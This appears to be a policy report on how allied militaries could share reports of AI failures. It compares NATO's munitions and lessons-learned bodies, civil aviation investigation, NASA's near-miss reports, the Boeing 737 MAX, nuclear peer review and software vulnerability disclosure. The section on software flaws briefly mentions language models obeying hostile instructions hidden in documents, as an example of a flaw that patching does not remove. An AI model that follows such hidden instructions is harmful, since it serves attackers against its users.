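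A NATO group on munitions safety began discussing a shared information centre in about 1984, and 70 government representatives agreed on the need for one in 1986. The US Navy drafted the founding agreement in 1988. France, the Netherlands, Norway, Britain and the United States signed first, and Canada joined in 1989. These six countries, out of NATO's 16 members at the time, ran a pilot at a university laboratory in Maryland and moved it to Brussels in 1991.

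By about 2016 the centre had 13 members, including Australia, which is not in NATO, and Sweden and Finland, which had not yet joined. It had also widened its work from insensitive munitions to the safety of ammunition throughout its life. Member nations fund and direct the centre, and their officials and approved contractors use its services free of charge.

MSIAC's most visible service is answering technical questions. By about 2016 it had answered more than 2,600, or roughly two a week since the first in October 1989. The first was about each nation's requirements for insensitive munitions, and the answer was that only the United States had a policy. MSIAC reports that by 2016 NATO had a mature policy and test standards, and members had put into service many designs that had been only ideas in 1989. This assessment comes from the centre's own staff, who do not estimate how many accidents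 the work prevented. But governments kept paying for the centre and more joined, which suggests they found it useful.

The centre also runs a database of more than 16,200 accident reports from nine nations, in a common format. Users can search by type of munition, cause, stage of the munition's life and other fields. MSIAC gives access only to government employees from the nations that contribute, and invites other nations to contribute so that they can join. Norway, Italy, Sweden and Finland have been members of the centre but are not among the nine. The searchable fields do not include how many munitions each nation stores or fires, so users cannot work out accident rates.

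An AI centre could copy the munitions centre's funding, voluntary membership and question service. For example, a Polish engineer could ask whether other members had seen a model make errors at dusk, and a specialist who knew every member's records could answer without revealing which country had the problem. The archive would be less useful than it is for munitions, because a report on a model may be out of date after the next update, while a report on how a shell reacts to fire may help for decades. An AI centre would therefore have to send warnings within hours or days, so it would need staff on duty as well as an archive.

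### Accidents that involve several nations

NATO also has an agreement on investigating accidents together, STANAG 3531. It goes back to at least 1980, when the US Army's *Army Regulation 385–42* (1980) put an earlier version into effect for American soldiers. NATO's *Safety Investigation and Reporting of Accidents/Incidents Involving Military Aircraft, Missiles, and/or UAVs* (2013) gives the agreement's purpose as standardising investigations and reports when an accident involves the people, equipment, property or facilities of two or more nations. A 2021 edition has replaced the 2013 edition.

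Naval Safety Command considers two provisions of the agreement especially useful. One allows a nation to conduct its own independent investigation if it asks to, which matters to the Americans because they share so little privileged information. The other provides for a coordination committee of the senior safety investigators from each nation involved. The committee takes no part in the investigation but helps the nations settle disagreements.

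Three crashes of US Marine Corps aircraft show how unevenly nations apply these provisions. After a helicopter crashed in Nepal in 2015, Nepal's armed forces guarded the wreckage, left it undisturbed, and led a joint investigation along the lines of the NATO agreement, which Nepal had never signed. Naval Safety Command reports no serious disputes.

When an MV-22B Osprey crashed in Norway, a founding member of NATO, in March 2022, Norway's civilian safety authority took charge of the investigation and regarded the agreement as more of a "suggestion" than an obligation. It at first kept the American investigators away from the site, the flight recorder and a crew member's video camera. During the dispute, Norwegian staff accidentally recorded over part of the video while viewing it. The Americans later gained access to the site and the recorder, and Naval Safety Command praises the help they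 then received from local people and Norwegian forces.

When another Osprey crashed in Australia in August 2023, a local coroner treated the site as a crime scene and excluded the American investigators. The Australian government took several days to point out that a 1963 law on visiting forces gave the Americans jurisdiction. Naval Safety Command later discovered that a Five Eyes standard, which the NATO agreement draws on, should have covered the case. The American investigators had not known about the standard, although the United States was a party to it.

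Naval Safety Command advises settling these matters before an exercise, with the host nation's military and the embassy involved. This is even more important for AI, because the evidence can disappear quickly. The Osprey that crashed in Norway stayed at the site until spring, but an update can overwrite a model while officials are still arguing about who may see it. Allies would need to agree in advance that whoever holds the model, the logs and the screen recordings will preserve them, even if nobody has decided who will investigate.

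The bridge-layer incident might also fall outside the agreement, because the drone flew normally and an artillery shell did the damage. Naval Safety Command notes that nations have even less guidance for accidents on land and at sea. A related NATO agreement on exchanging safety information, STANAG 3101, also concerns flying. An older report by AGARD, NATO's former aerospace research body, found that as flying hours and accidents declined, nations had more need to pool their data to spot trends early. That reason to cooperate will eventually apply to AI as well.

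### Lessons that nobody acts on

NATO's Joint Analysis and Lessons Learned Centre (JALLC), in Portugal, helps the alliance learn from exercises and operations. It manages an online portal to which NATO bodies and partner nations can submit observations, as Allied Command Transformation's *What is the NATO Lessons Learned Portal?* explains. An observation becomes a "lesson identified" once staff have found the cause, proposed a remedy and named the authority that should order it. It becomes a "lesson learned" only when somebody has carried out the remedy.

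Many submissions never get that far. In 2016, auditors looked at 142 lessons from five major exercises and found that the portal recorded only three (2 per cent) as learned. They also found that commands held back lessons they considered internal, according to NATO's *IBAN Performance Audit Report on the Need to Improve the Effectiveness* (2017). The auditors finished a follow-up audit in 2023. NATO's *IBAN Follow Up Performance Audit Report on the Lessons Learned Process* (2025) cites a JALLC review of selected exercises from 2019 and 2020, in which 85 of 152 lessons (56 per cent) had reached the final stage.

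That is a large improvement, though the two samples cover different exercises and may have had different amounts of time to mature. The label "learned" also does not guarantee that a remedy worked, because the authority responsible for the remedy applies the label itself and its staff validate the result only "as required", in the words of JALLC's *Lessons Learned*. A headquarters could rewrite a procedure, mark the lesson as learned and never check whether anyone follows the new version.

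In December 2021 the JALLC reported that 1,309 observations had made no progress for over a year. NATO's auditors gave several reasons for such delays. No single person or body was accountable for seeing a lesson through when several headquarters were involved. A headquarters that needed another to carry out a remedy had to send the other's chief of staff a signed letter. The other headquarters could approve the remedy or merely "note" it, in which case nothing more happened. The JALLC had only 50 posts and could not compel anyone to act, and some staff handled lessons as a second job.

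The quality of the entries was also a problem. One review found them full of acronyms and colloquial phrases that readers from other countries could misunderstand. After the Trident Juncture 2018 exercise, staff had 15 days from the concluding review to submit observations, and the JALLC thought the rush had made the observations worse. NATO's commands have told the alliance's resource board that the process has improved since the second audit, but the board still asked them to finish the three reforms on which the auditors had found limited progress.

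In *The Explorer* (2025), the JALLC's annual magazine, staff describe a prototype AI tool that summarises lessons on a topic in about three seconds. They warn that the portal content it draws on can be "very hit or miss". Better search would help a Polish engineer find a British report on errors at dusk, but only if the British had submitted one. NATO expects to replace the portal in 2027. The JALLC also keeps a full collection of lessons from the war in Ukraine for people with the right clearance, and a limited version that anyone can register to read.

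Personal trust affects which lessons militaries adopt. For *Formal Learning and Implementation in Military Operations*, Aanstoos and Hardt (2026) interviewed 17 officials from learning and doctrine offices in the American, British, French and Canadian militaries. They found that officials were most likely to choose lessons recommended by trusted experts inside their own military. The sample is small, but the finding would explain why a good report from abroad can go unused. Each programme office could reduce the problem by having an officer its engineers already trust receive allied reports.

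### Three designs for sharing AI reports

Allies could set up a central office for AI incidents, as they did for munitions. Nations would send it their reports, and its staff would look for patterns and warn everyone who used the affected product. Because a single team would see reports from different countries, it could notice, for example, that a British system's error at dusk and a Norwegian system's error in polar twilight had the same cause.

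Allies could share safety information through bilateral agreements, in which each pair of countries decides what to exchange. Close partners can share more this way than they would with the whole alliance. But the number of agreements grows quickly with the number of countries. The three AUKUS countries need three, while linking every pair among NATO's 32 members would take 496 (32 × 31 / 2). If Poland and Britain both have agreements only with the United States, a British report can reach Poland only if Britain lets the United States pass it on.

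In the third design, each country keeps its own database in a common format and answers queries from the others. A Polish officer could ask all of them at once whether anyone had seen version 4.2 mislabel vehicles in low light. Each database would return a yes, a no or a count, and its owner would decide whether to say more. Even counts can reveal secrets. Someone who asked how many failures Norway had recorded, and then how many were outside the Arctic, could subtract to find how many its Arctic units had. Countries could limit this risk by refusing queries about small groups and recording who asked what.

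| | Central office | Bilateral agreements | Shared queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Staff can warn all users within hours of receiving a report | Fast between close partners, slow through intermediaries | Answers in seconds, but only if somebody thinks to ask |
| Secrecy | One breach could expose every nation's reports | A breach exposes what one pair has shared | Full reports stay at home, though answers can reveal patterns |
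| Coverage | Every nation that joins and contributes | Patchy, and worst for small allies | Every nation that can run a compatible database |
| Political quarrel | Past reports survive, but a dispute over money or access could stop the work | Only the quarrelling pair loses its link | A nation can disconnect at once, and its past records go with it |

A combination looks better than any one of these. A small central office could hold only short summaries that nations had agreed in advance to release, which would limit the damage from a breach. Full reports could stay in national databases that other members could query, and countries that trusted each other could exchange video and models under bilateral agreements. Poland would then get the warning about dusk from the office within a day, use the databases to find out how common the error was, and ask Britain directly for pictures.

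The office would be more resilient if, like the munitions centre, it admitted only willing countries, because NATO as a whole acts by consensus and one member could block it. Members should also agree that nobody can withdraw summaries already sent. They should plan above all for a quarrel with the United States, because American companies supply so much of the software. The other members would then lose reports from the software's largest user. They could still compare their own experiences with American products, and would need to do so more if the United States had stopped telling them about faults.

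All three designs could fail as NATO's portal did, with plenty of reports and nobody obliged to act on them. A central office could at least record which programme offices acknowledged each warning and what they decided to do, and show that record to the other members.

### What governments have promised

No international commitment requires allies to share reports of AI failures. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, though it is not legally binding. These states agree that militaries should test AI rigorously throughout its life and be able to detect unintended behaviour and switch systems off. They also promise to keep discussing responsible use with one another, but the declaration does not commit them to reporting incidents to one another.

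*Pathways to Action*, a text from the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, mentions incident reporting by name. Paragraph 18 says states should keep audit trails and documentation, including "mechanisms for incident reporting and lessons learned". This recommendation is for action at the national level, so a state could satisfy it with a system that no ally sees. Paragraph 23 encourages states to exchange lessons learned internationally, but only as a voluntary way to build confidence. Paragraph 21 may be more practical. It encourages each state to name an official to coordinate responsible military AI, including cooperation with other countries, which would at least give the British brigade a contact in Warsaw.

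Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reports that only 35 of the 85 states at the summit signed the declaration, and that the United States and China did not. About 60 states, including the United States, had endorsed the texts of the two earlier summits. Delegates said tension between America and its European allies had made some governments hesitate. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma", in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves more than their adversaries do. Governments that reject limits on use might still agree to report incidents to an ally, because reporting does not restrict what a military may do with AI.

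The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) asked states about incidents more directly in five regional consultations in 2025, which Afina summarises in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*. Each included a tabletop exercise on an invented case in which a military AI system first worked as intended but had unintended effects, and then malfunctioned. Participants wanted clear procedures for such events, including immediate suspension of the system and specialist units to find the cause. They also wanted contracts to specify the supplier's liability. This particularly concerned buyers in the Global South, who might have no effective way to pursue a foreign company.

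Participants in the exercises favoured cooperating after an incident, including communicating with allies and neighbours, and thought some cases could be shared with the wider international community as examples to learn from. They asked who should lead a joint investigation but did not settle the question. The same question delayed the Americans' access to the evidence in the Norwegian crash.

In a separate part of the exercise, on buying AI, participants from Europe and North America were fairly open to independent third-party reviews, while those from West Asia and the Middle East gave such reviews almost no votes and preferred to take over all maintenance from the supplier. Afina records what people said in discussions, which may differ from what their governments would sign. Still, an arrangement that begins with European and North American states would probably meet less resistance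 to outside reviewers than a global one.

### Adversaries and free-riders

The main objection to sharing reports of weaknesses is that an enemy could obtain and use them. The risk grows with the number of recipients. If each country has a 2 per cent chance of leaking a given report, independently of the others, giving it to five countries creates about a 10 per cent chance of a leak. Giving it to 32 raises that to about 48 per cent. An enemy who learned that the software fails at dusk could move launchers then, or disguise them as bridge-layers.

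If Britain keeps the report to itself, the enemy may still discover the weakness by watching what the drones miss, and meanwhile the other users have no reason to guard against it. Secrecy makes most sense when an enemy could easily exploit a flaw but is unlikely to find it alone, and when users could do nothing about it even if they knew. But users can guard against the dusk error by checking friendly positions or by not relying on the software after sunset. Britain could send that advice to everyone who runs the software and share the technical details only with the few countries that need them to build a fix.

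The other complaint is that some countries will read everyone's reports and contribute none. This is unfair, and a government that expects others to stay silent also has less reason to expose its own failures. The munitions database addresses this by admitting only contributors. An AI database could do the same, but a small country with few systems may have had no incidents to report. It could instead contribute its hours of use and regular reports of zero incidents, which the others need to calculate failure rates.

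Reciprocity is a sensible condition for access to an archive, but not for urgent warnings. Once Britain has cleared a summary for release, sending it to one more ally takes almost no extra work. If Britain withheld the warning from an ally that never contributed, that ally's drones could mistake a British bridge-layer for a launcher the next time the two armies served together.

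## What aviation, nuclear power and software security show

Civil aviation, nuclear power and software security all had to find ways to pass warnings between organisations that compete, distrust one another or answer to different governments. Most of their arrangements followed a disaster that someone could have prevented with information another organisation already had. Allied militaries can ask the same questions about each arrangement: who reports failures, what protects those who report, who analyses the reports, what information is shared, who has to act on it, and how anyone knows whether the arrangement works.

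### How countries investigate an air accident together

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that sets the rules for international civil aviation, deals with accidents. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, updates the annex. ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024) makes prevention the sole objective of an investigation, so courts and disciplinary bodies must run separate proceedings. Each country must also keep its investigators independent of its aviation authorities.

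The country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation. It must quickly notify the countries of registry, operation, design and manufacture, even if details are missing. Each of these countries can send a representative, with advisers from the airline or the manufacturer, to examine the wreckage, see all the relevant evidence and join the discussion of causes. A country whose citizens died has fewer rights. Its expert can visit the site, follow the investigation's progress and receive the final report, but sees only the evidence investigators have approved for release.

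If allies applied these rules to the destruction of the bridge-laying vehicle, Britain would take part in the investigation as the operator and the United States as the designer. The shell destroyed a German vehicle, but because nobody was hurt, Germany would have a right to take part only if the incident happened on German soil. Allies would probably want to change that rule.

Poland, as another user of the same product, would also stay outside the investigation. In aviation, the designer's country must give a country in that position the safety information it needs, as it must for every country with the aircraft on its register (FAA 2022, a review by the US Federal Aviation Administration). Each of them then decides whether the aircraft may fly. No public agreement requires any government to share such information about military AI.

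Investigators may release witness statements and cockpit recordings for other purposes only if a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the harm to future investigations. The final report should appear within 12 months, and if it does not, the lead country must publish a progress statement on each anniversary. Investigators can issue recommendations at any stage, and a government that receives one has 90 days to reply with its action or its reasons for taking none. By contrast, a NATO headquarters may respond to a remedy that another proposes by simply "noting" it.

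The lead country controls the release of all information about the investigation, as the American investigators at the NTSB point out. This is the weak point, because that country's government may own the airline or run air traffic control. In March, ICAO (2026) announced changes to the annex to stop conflicts of interest from halting or compromising investigations.

Annex 13 does not apply to military aircraft. Since 26 November 2026 it has covered some civil drones, and it counts the remote pilot's station and the control link as evidence along with the wreckage. Allies could use that wording almost unchanged.

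### NASA's reporting system for near misses

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone aboard. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

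The FAA paid for the Aviation Safety Reporting System but asked NASA to run it. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognised that pilots would not trust a body that could punish them. The system opened in April 1976 and takes reports from pilots, controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and anyone else involved in flying.

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* explains that if a pilot breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days, the FAA may still find a violation but will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate. This waiver applies only if the pilot acted inadvertently and has had no violation in the previous five years. It excludes crimes, accidents and conduct that shows a lack of competence.

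NASA's scheme is more generous than the proposed Pentagon programme. Under the terms NASA gives pilots, a sergeant who approved a strike on a wrongly labelled lorry could safely report the mistake if somebody stopped the strike in time, but would have no protection if the strike killed the driver.

Two analysts read each report within five working days and may telephone the reporter. They then remove every identifying detail, return the slip with the reporter's name as proof of filing, and destroy the original. Militaries would find this process hard to copy for AI. To trace an error, an engineer needs to know the exact model version and when the error occurred, and those details could identify the unit and perhaps the operator.

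NASA received about 400 reports a month when its aviation safety reporting program began, and now usually receives more than 10,000. It has handled over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. NASA cannot order corrections itself, so it sends each alert to an organization that can. In 2023, one alert led the FAA to find that two of its charts gave different directions for the same holding pattern, and the agency promised to correct them.

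The number of reports does not measure how often accidents happen. It fell by 39 per cent in 2020, when the pandemic reduced air travel, but this did not mean that each flight had become safer. NASA credits the reporting system with contributing to several lasting changes, including the 1981 rule against idle conversation in the cockpit during critical phases of flight. It also concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the reports prevented.

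### The safety team and its 83 per cent

The FAA and the airline industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team in 1997 to decide what to do about known risks. The team studies accidents and, increasingly, data that airlines share voluntarily, then selects changes for airlines to adopt. Airlines don't have to adopt them, but FAA inspectors check whether an airline has at least considered each risk.

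The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) describes a problem with false alarms that would be familiar to anyone running recognition software. Pilots reported that the system warning them when they were flying too close to the ground sometimes gave false alarms, and that crews were starting to take less notice of it. Analysts identified the conditions that set off the false alarms, the team recommended two changes, and reports of false alarms fell. An airline working alone might have blamed its pilots for ignoring the warnings.

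The FAA reports that the fatality risk in US commercial aviation fell by 83 per cent from 1998 to 2008. The risk measure counts full planeloads, so a crash that kills everyone aboard adds one and one that kills a quarter of them adds 0.25. This is a better measure than the number of deaths, which depends on how full each plane was. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) lists 65 accidents that add up to 13.9 planeloads.

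The FAA credits the 83 per cent to new aircraft and regulations as well as to the safety team. Flying has also become safer worldwide, from one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025, according to the airlines' trade association (IATA, 2026). Fatal accidents are so rare that it is hard to judge safety from a single year. ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge* reports 4 fatal accidents in 2025, down from 10, yet deaths rose from 296 to 387.

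Allied militaries would find it even harder to measure success by counting disasters. Suppose AI causes a serious friendly-fire accident twice a decade on average. Even if nothing improved, there would be about a 14 per cent chance (e<sup>−2</sup>) of a decade without one, which would look like success. A fall from 200 near misses a year to 150 would be much harder to explain by chance, provided that people were as willing to report them as before.

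Having good data does not ensure that anyone acts on them. In January 2025, a US Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. Federal investigators then found that the FAA already had records of more than 15,000 occasions since October 2021 on which a helicopter and an airliner had come close to each other there.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

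On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX of the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157. On both flights a single sensor gave a false reading of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In response, software called MCAS, which Boeing had added to make the controls feel like those of earlier 737s, repeatedly pushed the nose down.

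The Lion Air crash followed a near miss. The evening before, another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault and saved it by cutting power to the motor that MCAS was driving. Indonesian investigators found that this crew's entry in the maintenance log left out most of what had happened, so the next crew took off without knowing about it.

Boeing quickly issued a bulletin after the Lion Air crash, on 6 November, and the FAA followed a day later, according to AIN's *Emergency AD Addresses Faulty Sensors in Boeing 737 Max* (2018). The FAA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive (AD) 2018-23-51* (2018) accurately warned the aircraft's owners and operators that one false sensor reading could cause repeated nose-down commands and possibly a crash. It gave pilots a procedure to follow but did not name MCAS, the software that issued those commands. Boeing described the software to airlines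 a few days later, and many pilots learned only then that it existed.

The FAA also told Boeing at once to address the software. In December 2018, FAA staff estimated that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if the software wasn't fixed. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the change. Airlines and passengers did not learn of the estimate until a congressional hearing a year later.

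The regulator, the manufacturer and the airlines already knew about the fault that caused the Ethiopian crash. Their interim remedy depended on pilots recognising the fault among several simultaneous alarms and responding correctly within seconds. The Ethiopian crew cut power to the motor that moved the tail's control surface, but at their speed they could not move the surface by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

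The British advice to check the software's labels at dusk is a similar interim remedy, because it depends on operators who may have 14 other recommendations waiting. Such a warning should come with a date by which users stop relying on it.

Concealment made the 737 MAX more dangerous. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which its Democratic staff wrote, attributes the crashes to design flaws, faulty assumptions about pilots' responses, and management failures at both Boeing and the FAA. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists a culture of concealment among the report's main factors. According to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*, the staff found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA, its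 customers and pilots. The committee's Republicans called the report partisan, but it is not in dispute that pilots' manuals left out MCAS. Annex 13 relies on the designer's country to understand the design, so it works badly if the manufacturer has not explained it to its own regulator.

After the Ethiopian Airlines crash, the FAA told other regulators that it did not yet have the data to draw conclusions or act (FAA 2019). China and the European Union grounded the Boeing 737 MAX anyway, and the United States followed on 13 March. Allies that buy American AI would benefit from the same freedom to suspend a product before the United States does. They could use that freedom only if the contract and the system's design let them switch off one model without losing the whole headquarters network.

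FAA (2020) required new flight control software, new procedures and wiring changes. MCAS now compares two sensors and disregards them if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees, and it pushes the nose down only once per event. The investigation of the Ethiopian crash lasted until December 2022, well past the 12-month target. American investigators thought the Ethiopian report neglected the crew's performance, and they published their comments themselves after Ethiopia left the final version of those comments out of its report.

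### Nuclear power

Nuclear power's reporting system also began with a near miss that nobody passed on. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, but the reactor was running at low power and they found the cause in time. In March 1979, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. The operators made the same mistake, and about half of the core melted. An engineer at the manufacturer had urged the company to warn its customers about the Davis-Besse event, but it had not sent the warning.

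American nuclear plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) nine months after the Three Mile Island accident. About every two years, INPO sends a team that includes staff from other operators to each plant. The team watches people at work for a couple of weeks and grades the plant, and all the companies' chief executives hear the grades at a closed meeting. INPO has no legal power, but the industry's insurer takes its grades into account.

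Embarrassment in front of their peers has proved a strong incentive for executives. In 1987, the US regulator shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO, which had criticised the plant for years, then sent a harsh assessment to the company's directors, and the two most senior executives soon left.

Nuclear power companies cooperated because an accident at one plant could close the others. After Three Mile Island, regulators imposed costly changes on every American operator, including those with good records. *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees's 1994 book about the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), takes its title from this shared risk. Cooperation was also easier because most power companies in 1979 were regional monopolies, so they gave up little by showing a neighbour how they ran a plant.

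In 1983, tests at the Ignalina plant in Soviet Lithuania showed that lowering the control rods into a Chernobyl-type reactor could briefly raise its power instead of reducing it. The designers told the other plants and promised restrictions but never imposed them, so in NATO's terms the lesson was identified but not learned. The effect contributed to the explosion at Chernobyl in 1986.

Operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow in May 1989. Its members send engineers to review one another's plants, as INPO does. Adversary states could agree to this because it involved civil power stations rather than weapons, and because Chernobyl had damaged public support for reactors in the West as well. The operators joined in their own names, so their governments did not have to negotiate a treaty.

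Governments have a separate channel, the International Reporting System for Operating Experience, run by the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Nuclear Energy Agency, a body of mostly Western countries. More than 30 countries contribute analyses of events and their causes, very roughly 80 a year, or about one for every five reactors in the world. Regulators and operators can read the reports, while the public gets a summary every few years. The system includes only events that others can learn from, so it cannot show whether accidents are becoming rarer.

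INPO and WANO keep their peer reviews confidential, which makes people franker but leaves outsiders unable to judge the reviews. In 1992, a US appeals court let the nuclear regulator withhold INPO's reports from a campaign group, partly because INPO might otherwise have stopped supplying them voluntarily. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, WANO widened its reviews to cover emergency preparedness and some aspects of plant design, and made them more frequent. Outside experts might have pointed out the gaps in the reviews earlier if they had been able to read them.

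The nuclear industry does have one good public measure, the number of unplanned automatic shutdowns. At American plants, these fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. INPO was responsible for only part of that decline, because regulators tightened their rules over the same period and operators earned more when their plants kept running. The closest equivalent for military AI would be the number of times per 1,000 hours of use that operators had to override or disconnect a system.

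### Software flaws with and without a patch

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds a software flaw tells the supplier privately and gives it time to fix the flaw, often 90 days, before publishing. If several suppliers share the flaw or one of them does not answer, a neutral coordinator can step in. The researcher's main protection is the supplier's promise not to sue, which is weaker than a pilot's immunity.

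A public list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) gives each software flaw a number. MITRE has run the list since 1999 with American government money. When researchers disclosed a serious flaw in a widely used logging program in 2021, every organisation could use the number CVE-2021-44228 to search its own systems for the flaw. But the list depends on a single government. In April 2025 it came within a day of losing its funding, and the European Union opened its own database the next month.

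Software users generally do not have to install security fixes. A 2021 order requires American civilian agencies to fix, by a set deadline, flaws that attackers are known to be using, but it does not cover national security systems. The usual statistics, such as the number of flaws found or the time taken to fix them, do not show how many attacks this work prevented. Software maintainers also struggle to keep up with the flaws that AI now finds.

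This arrangement suits flaws that exist in particular versions and can be removed with a patch, but many AI flaws are not like that. When a language model follows hostile instructions hidden in a document, there is no faulty line of code to correct, and other companies' models are vulnerable to the same kind of attack. Retraining might cut the attack's success rate from 20 per cent to 2 per cent, but it is debatable whether the supplier could then call the flaw fixed. If not, publishing it after 90 days would inform attackers without giving users a fix.

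It is also unclear what should get its own number. If the whole class of hidden-instruction attacks shared one number, the Polish office could not tell from it whether its own model was unusually weak. A separate number for every model and every wording of the attack would make the list too long to use. Recording both classes and instances, as Sinha and colleagues recommend, would help. Each entry would still need to give a failure rate and the test conditions, which a CVE number does not require.

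A bill in the US House would begin to deal with this for civil AI. Representatives Ross, Hurd and Beyer introduced the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 18 June, and the House Science Committee sent it to the full House by 29 votes to 0. It does not appear to have become law as of early December. A predecessor would have added AI systems to the existing National Vulnerability Database (CyberScoop, 2024). The same committee approved that bill, but it never became law.

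The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) would have the standards institute NIST build a national database of AI flaws or adapt an existing one. NIST would first bring companies, researchers and agencies together to agree on definitions of nine terms, including vulnerability, hazard, incident and misuse. The bill defines a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of "an explicit or implicit policy" on safety, security or other undesirable effects. This definition doesn't require anyone to have intended or suffered harm, so it is wide enough to cover a mistake like the Patriot's, which involved no attacker. But two allies with different policies could disagree about whether the same behaviour is a flaw.

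Reporting to the database would be voluntary, and the bill would not require suppliers to fix flaws. For incidents, NIST would only consider a tracking process and assess whether it was worth the cost. NIST would report to Congress within three years of enactment. The bill gives the Pentagon no specific role, and classified failures could not go into a public database. Allied militaries would still benefit, because a civilian's report about a commercial model might apply to the copy used in a headquarters system. If NIST's definitions are widely adopted, allies could also use them in their own classified reports.

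### Which conditions allied military AI meets

| Condition | How it helped elsewhere | Does allied military AI meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Common technology | Every 737 MAX had MCAS, so one warning suited every airline | Partly. Allies buy the same products but run them with different versions, data and settings |
| Frequent minor events | NASA receives over 10,000 reports a month | Probably for office and analysis software, though few users report errors. Rarely for weapons in peacetime |
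| An analyst independent of the regulator | Pilots report to NASA because the FAA can punish them | No. The Pentagon's proposed programme would keep reports inside the department that buys the systems and disciplines their users |
| Shared reputational risk | Three Mile Island hurt every American nuclear operator | Partly. One army's error could turn voters elsewhere against the same software, but the other armies can blame its operators or its rules |
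| A duty to answer | Governments have 90 days to reply to a recommendation under Annex 13 | No public agreement creates one |

Governments can change some of these answers more easily than others. They could create an independent analyst within a year or two by giving the job to a body that neither buys weapons nor disciplines anyone, much as they did with the munitions safety centre. They could write a 90-day deadline for replies into a memorandum between defence ministries. They cannot make minor events happen often, but they can record the ones that do happen.

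Reputational risk is the hardest to predict. It made nuclear operators strict with one another because the public did not distinguish between them. If voters also come to treat allied militaries that use AI as a group, a careful army will have a strong reason to help a careless ally improve. It will have less reason if it expects to escape blame for the ally's mistakes.

### Where the comparison breaks down

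Telling pilots about the mountain near Dulles did not make it more dangerous, but a warning about a flaw in a military AI system can help an enemy who obtains it. Software security has always faced attackers, and the practice there is to keep a flaw secret until users can install a patch, then publish it widely. Militaries could do the same for flaws that a supplier can repair. If a flaw has no patch, there is no clear point at which to end the secrecy, and allies would have to keep deciding who may know about it.

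Secrecy also limits who can learn from a warning. NASA's monthly newsletter is typically read over 1.5 million times a year, and any pilot can open it at home. A classified bulletin about a drone's software may never reach the sergeant who flies the drone. WANO keeps its findings from the public but shares them among its members. Allied militaries could do the same, but they would be sharing information about their weapons rather than about power stations.

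The most awkward difference is that AI systems change much faster than airliners. A model that its supplier updates every month will change three times before a 90-day disclosure deadline and 12 times before a final report under Annex 13 is due. If each update has a 10 per cent chance of altering the behaviour a finding describes, the finding has a 73 per cent chance of still being true after three updates and 28 per cent after 12 (0.9<sup>12</sup>). An ally would have to repeat the test before relying on a year-old report of an AI failure, and could do so only if the report included the test cases.

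## From a finding to a changed design

Polish operators who are warned about the dusk error can be careful, but the software will keep labelling bridge-laying vehicles as rocket launchers until somebody changes it. Changing it takes work by the supplier, test centres and every military that runs the software, and a finding can stall with any of them.

### Following the dusk error to a fix

The supplier's engineers first run the exact model file from the British drone on the original video to see whether it gives the same wrong label. If they can't reproduce the error, they should leave the report open, because they may have the wrong file. If they can, they try new pictures, changing one condition at a time. If the software mislabels 40 of 200 bridge-layers at dusk but only 2 of 200 at noon, the light clearly matters. If a second camera gives the same result, the camera probably isn't the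 cause.

The next step is to rate the error's severity. Each country can score it for itself, as with red-team findings, but the supplier has only one queue of work. If the supplier averaged the scores, low scores from allies that never fly at dusk would delay a repair for one that flies every evening. If it went by the highest score, every customer would be tempted to call its own problems critical. One safeguard would be to require any country that calls a flaw critical to stop using the affected function until the repair arrives.

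The allies and the supplier then choose among five kinds of fix:

| Fix | In this case | How soon | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict use | Ignore launcher labels after sunset | Same day | Units lose the function when they may need it most |
| Change the interface | Show on screen that nobody has tested this version at dusk | Days or weeks | Busy operators may stop noticing the message |
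| Add a check | Send no target to the artillery if data on friendly positions is over five minutes old | Weeks | Civilian lorries do not report their positions |
| Retrain | Add dusk pictures of bridge-layers to the training data | Weeks, plus testing | Other labels may change |
| Withdraw | Switch the software off | Same day | Crews return to slower methods, which have errors of their own |

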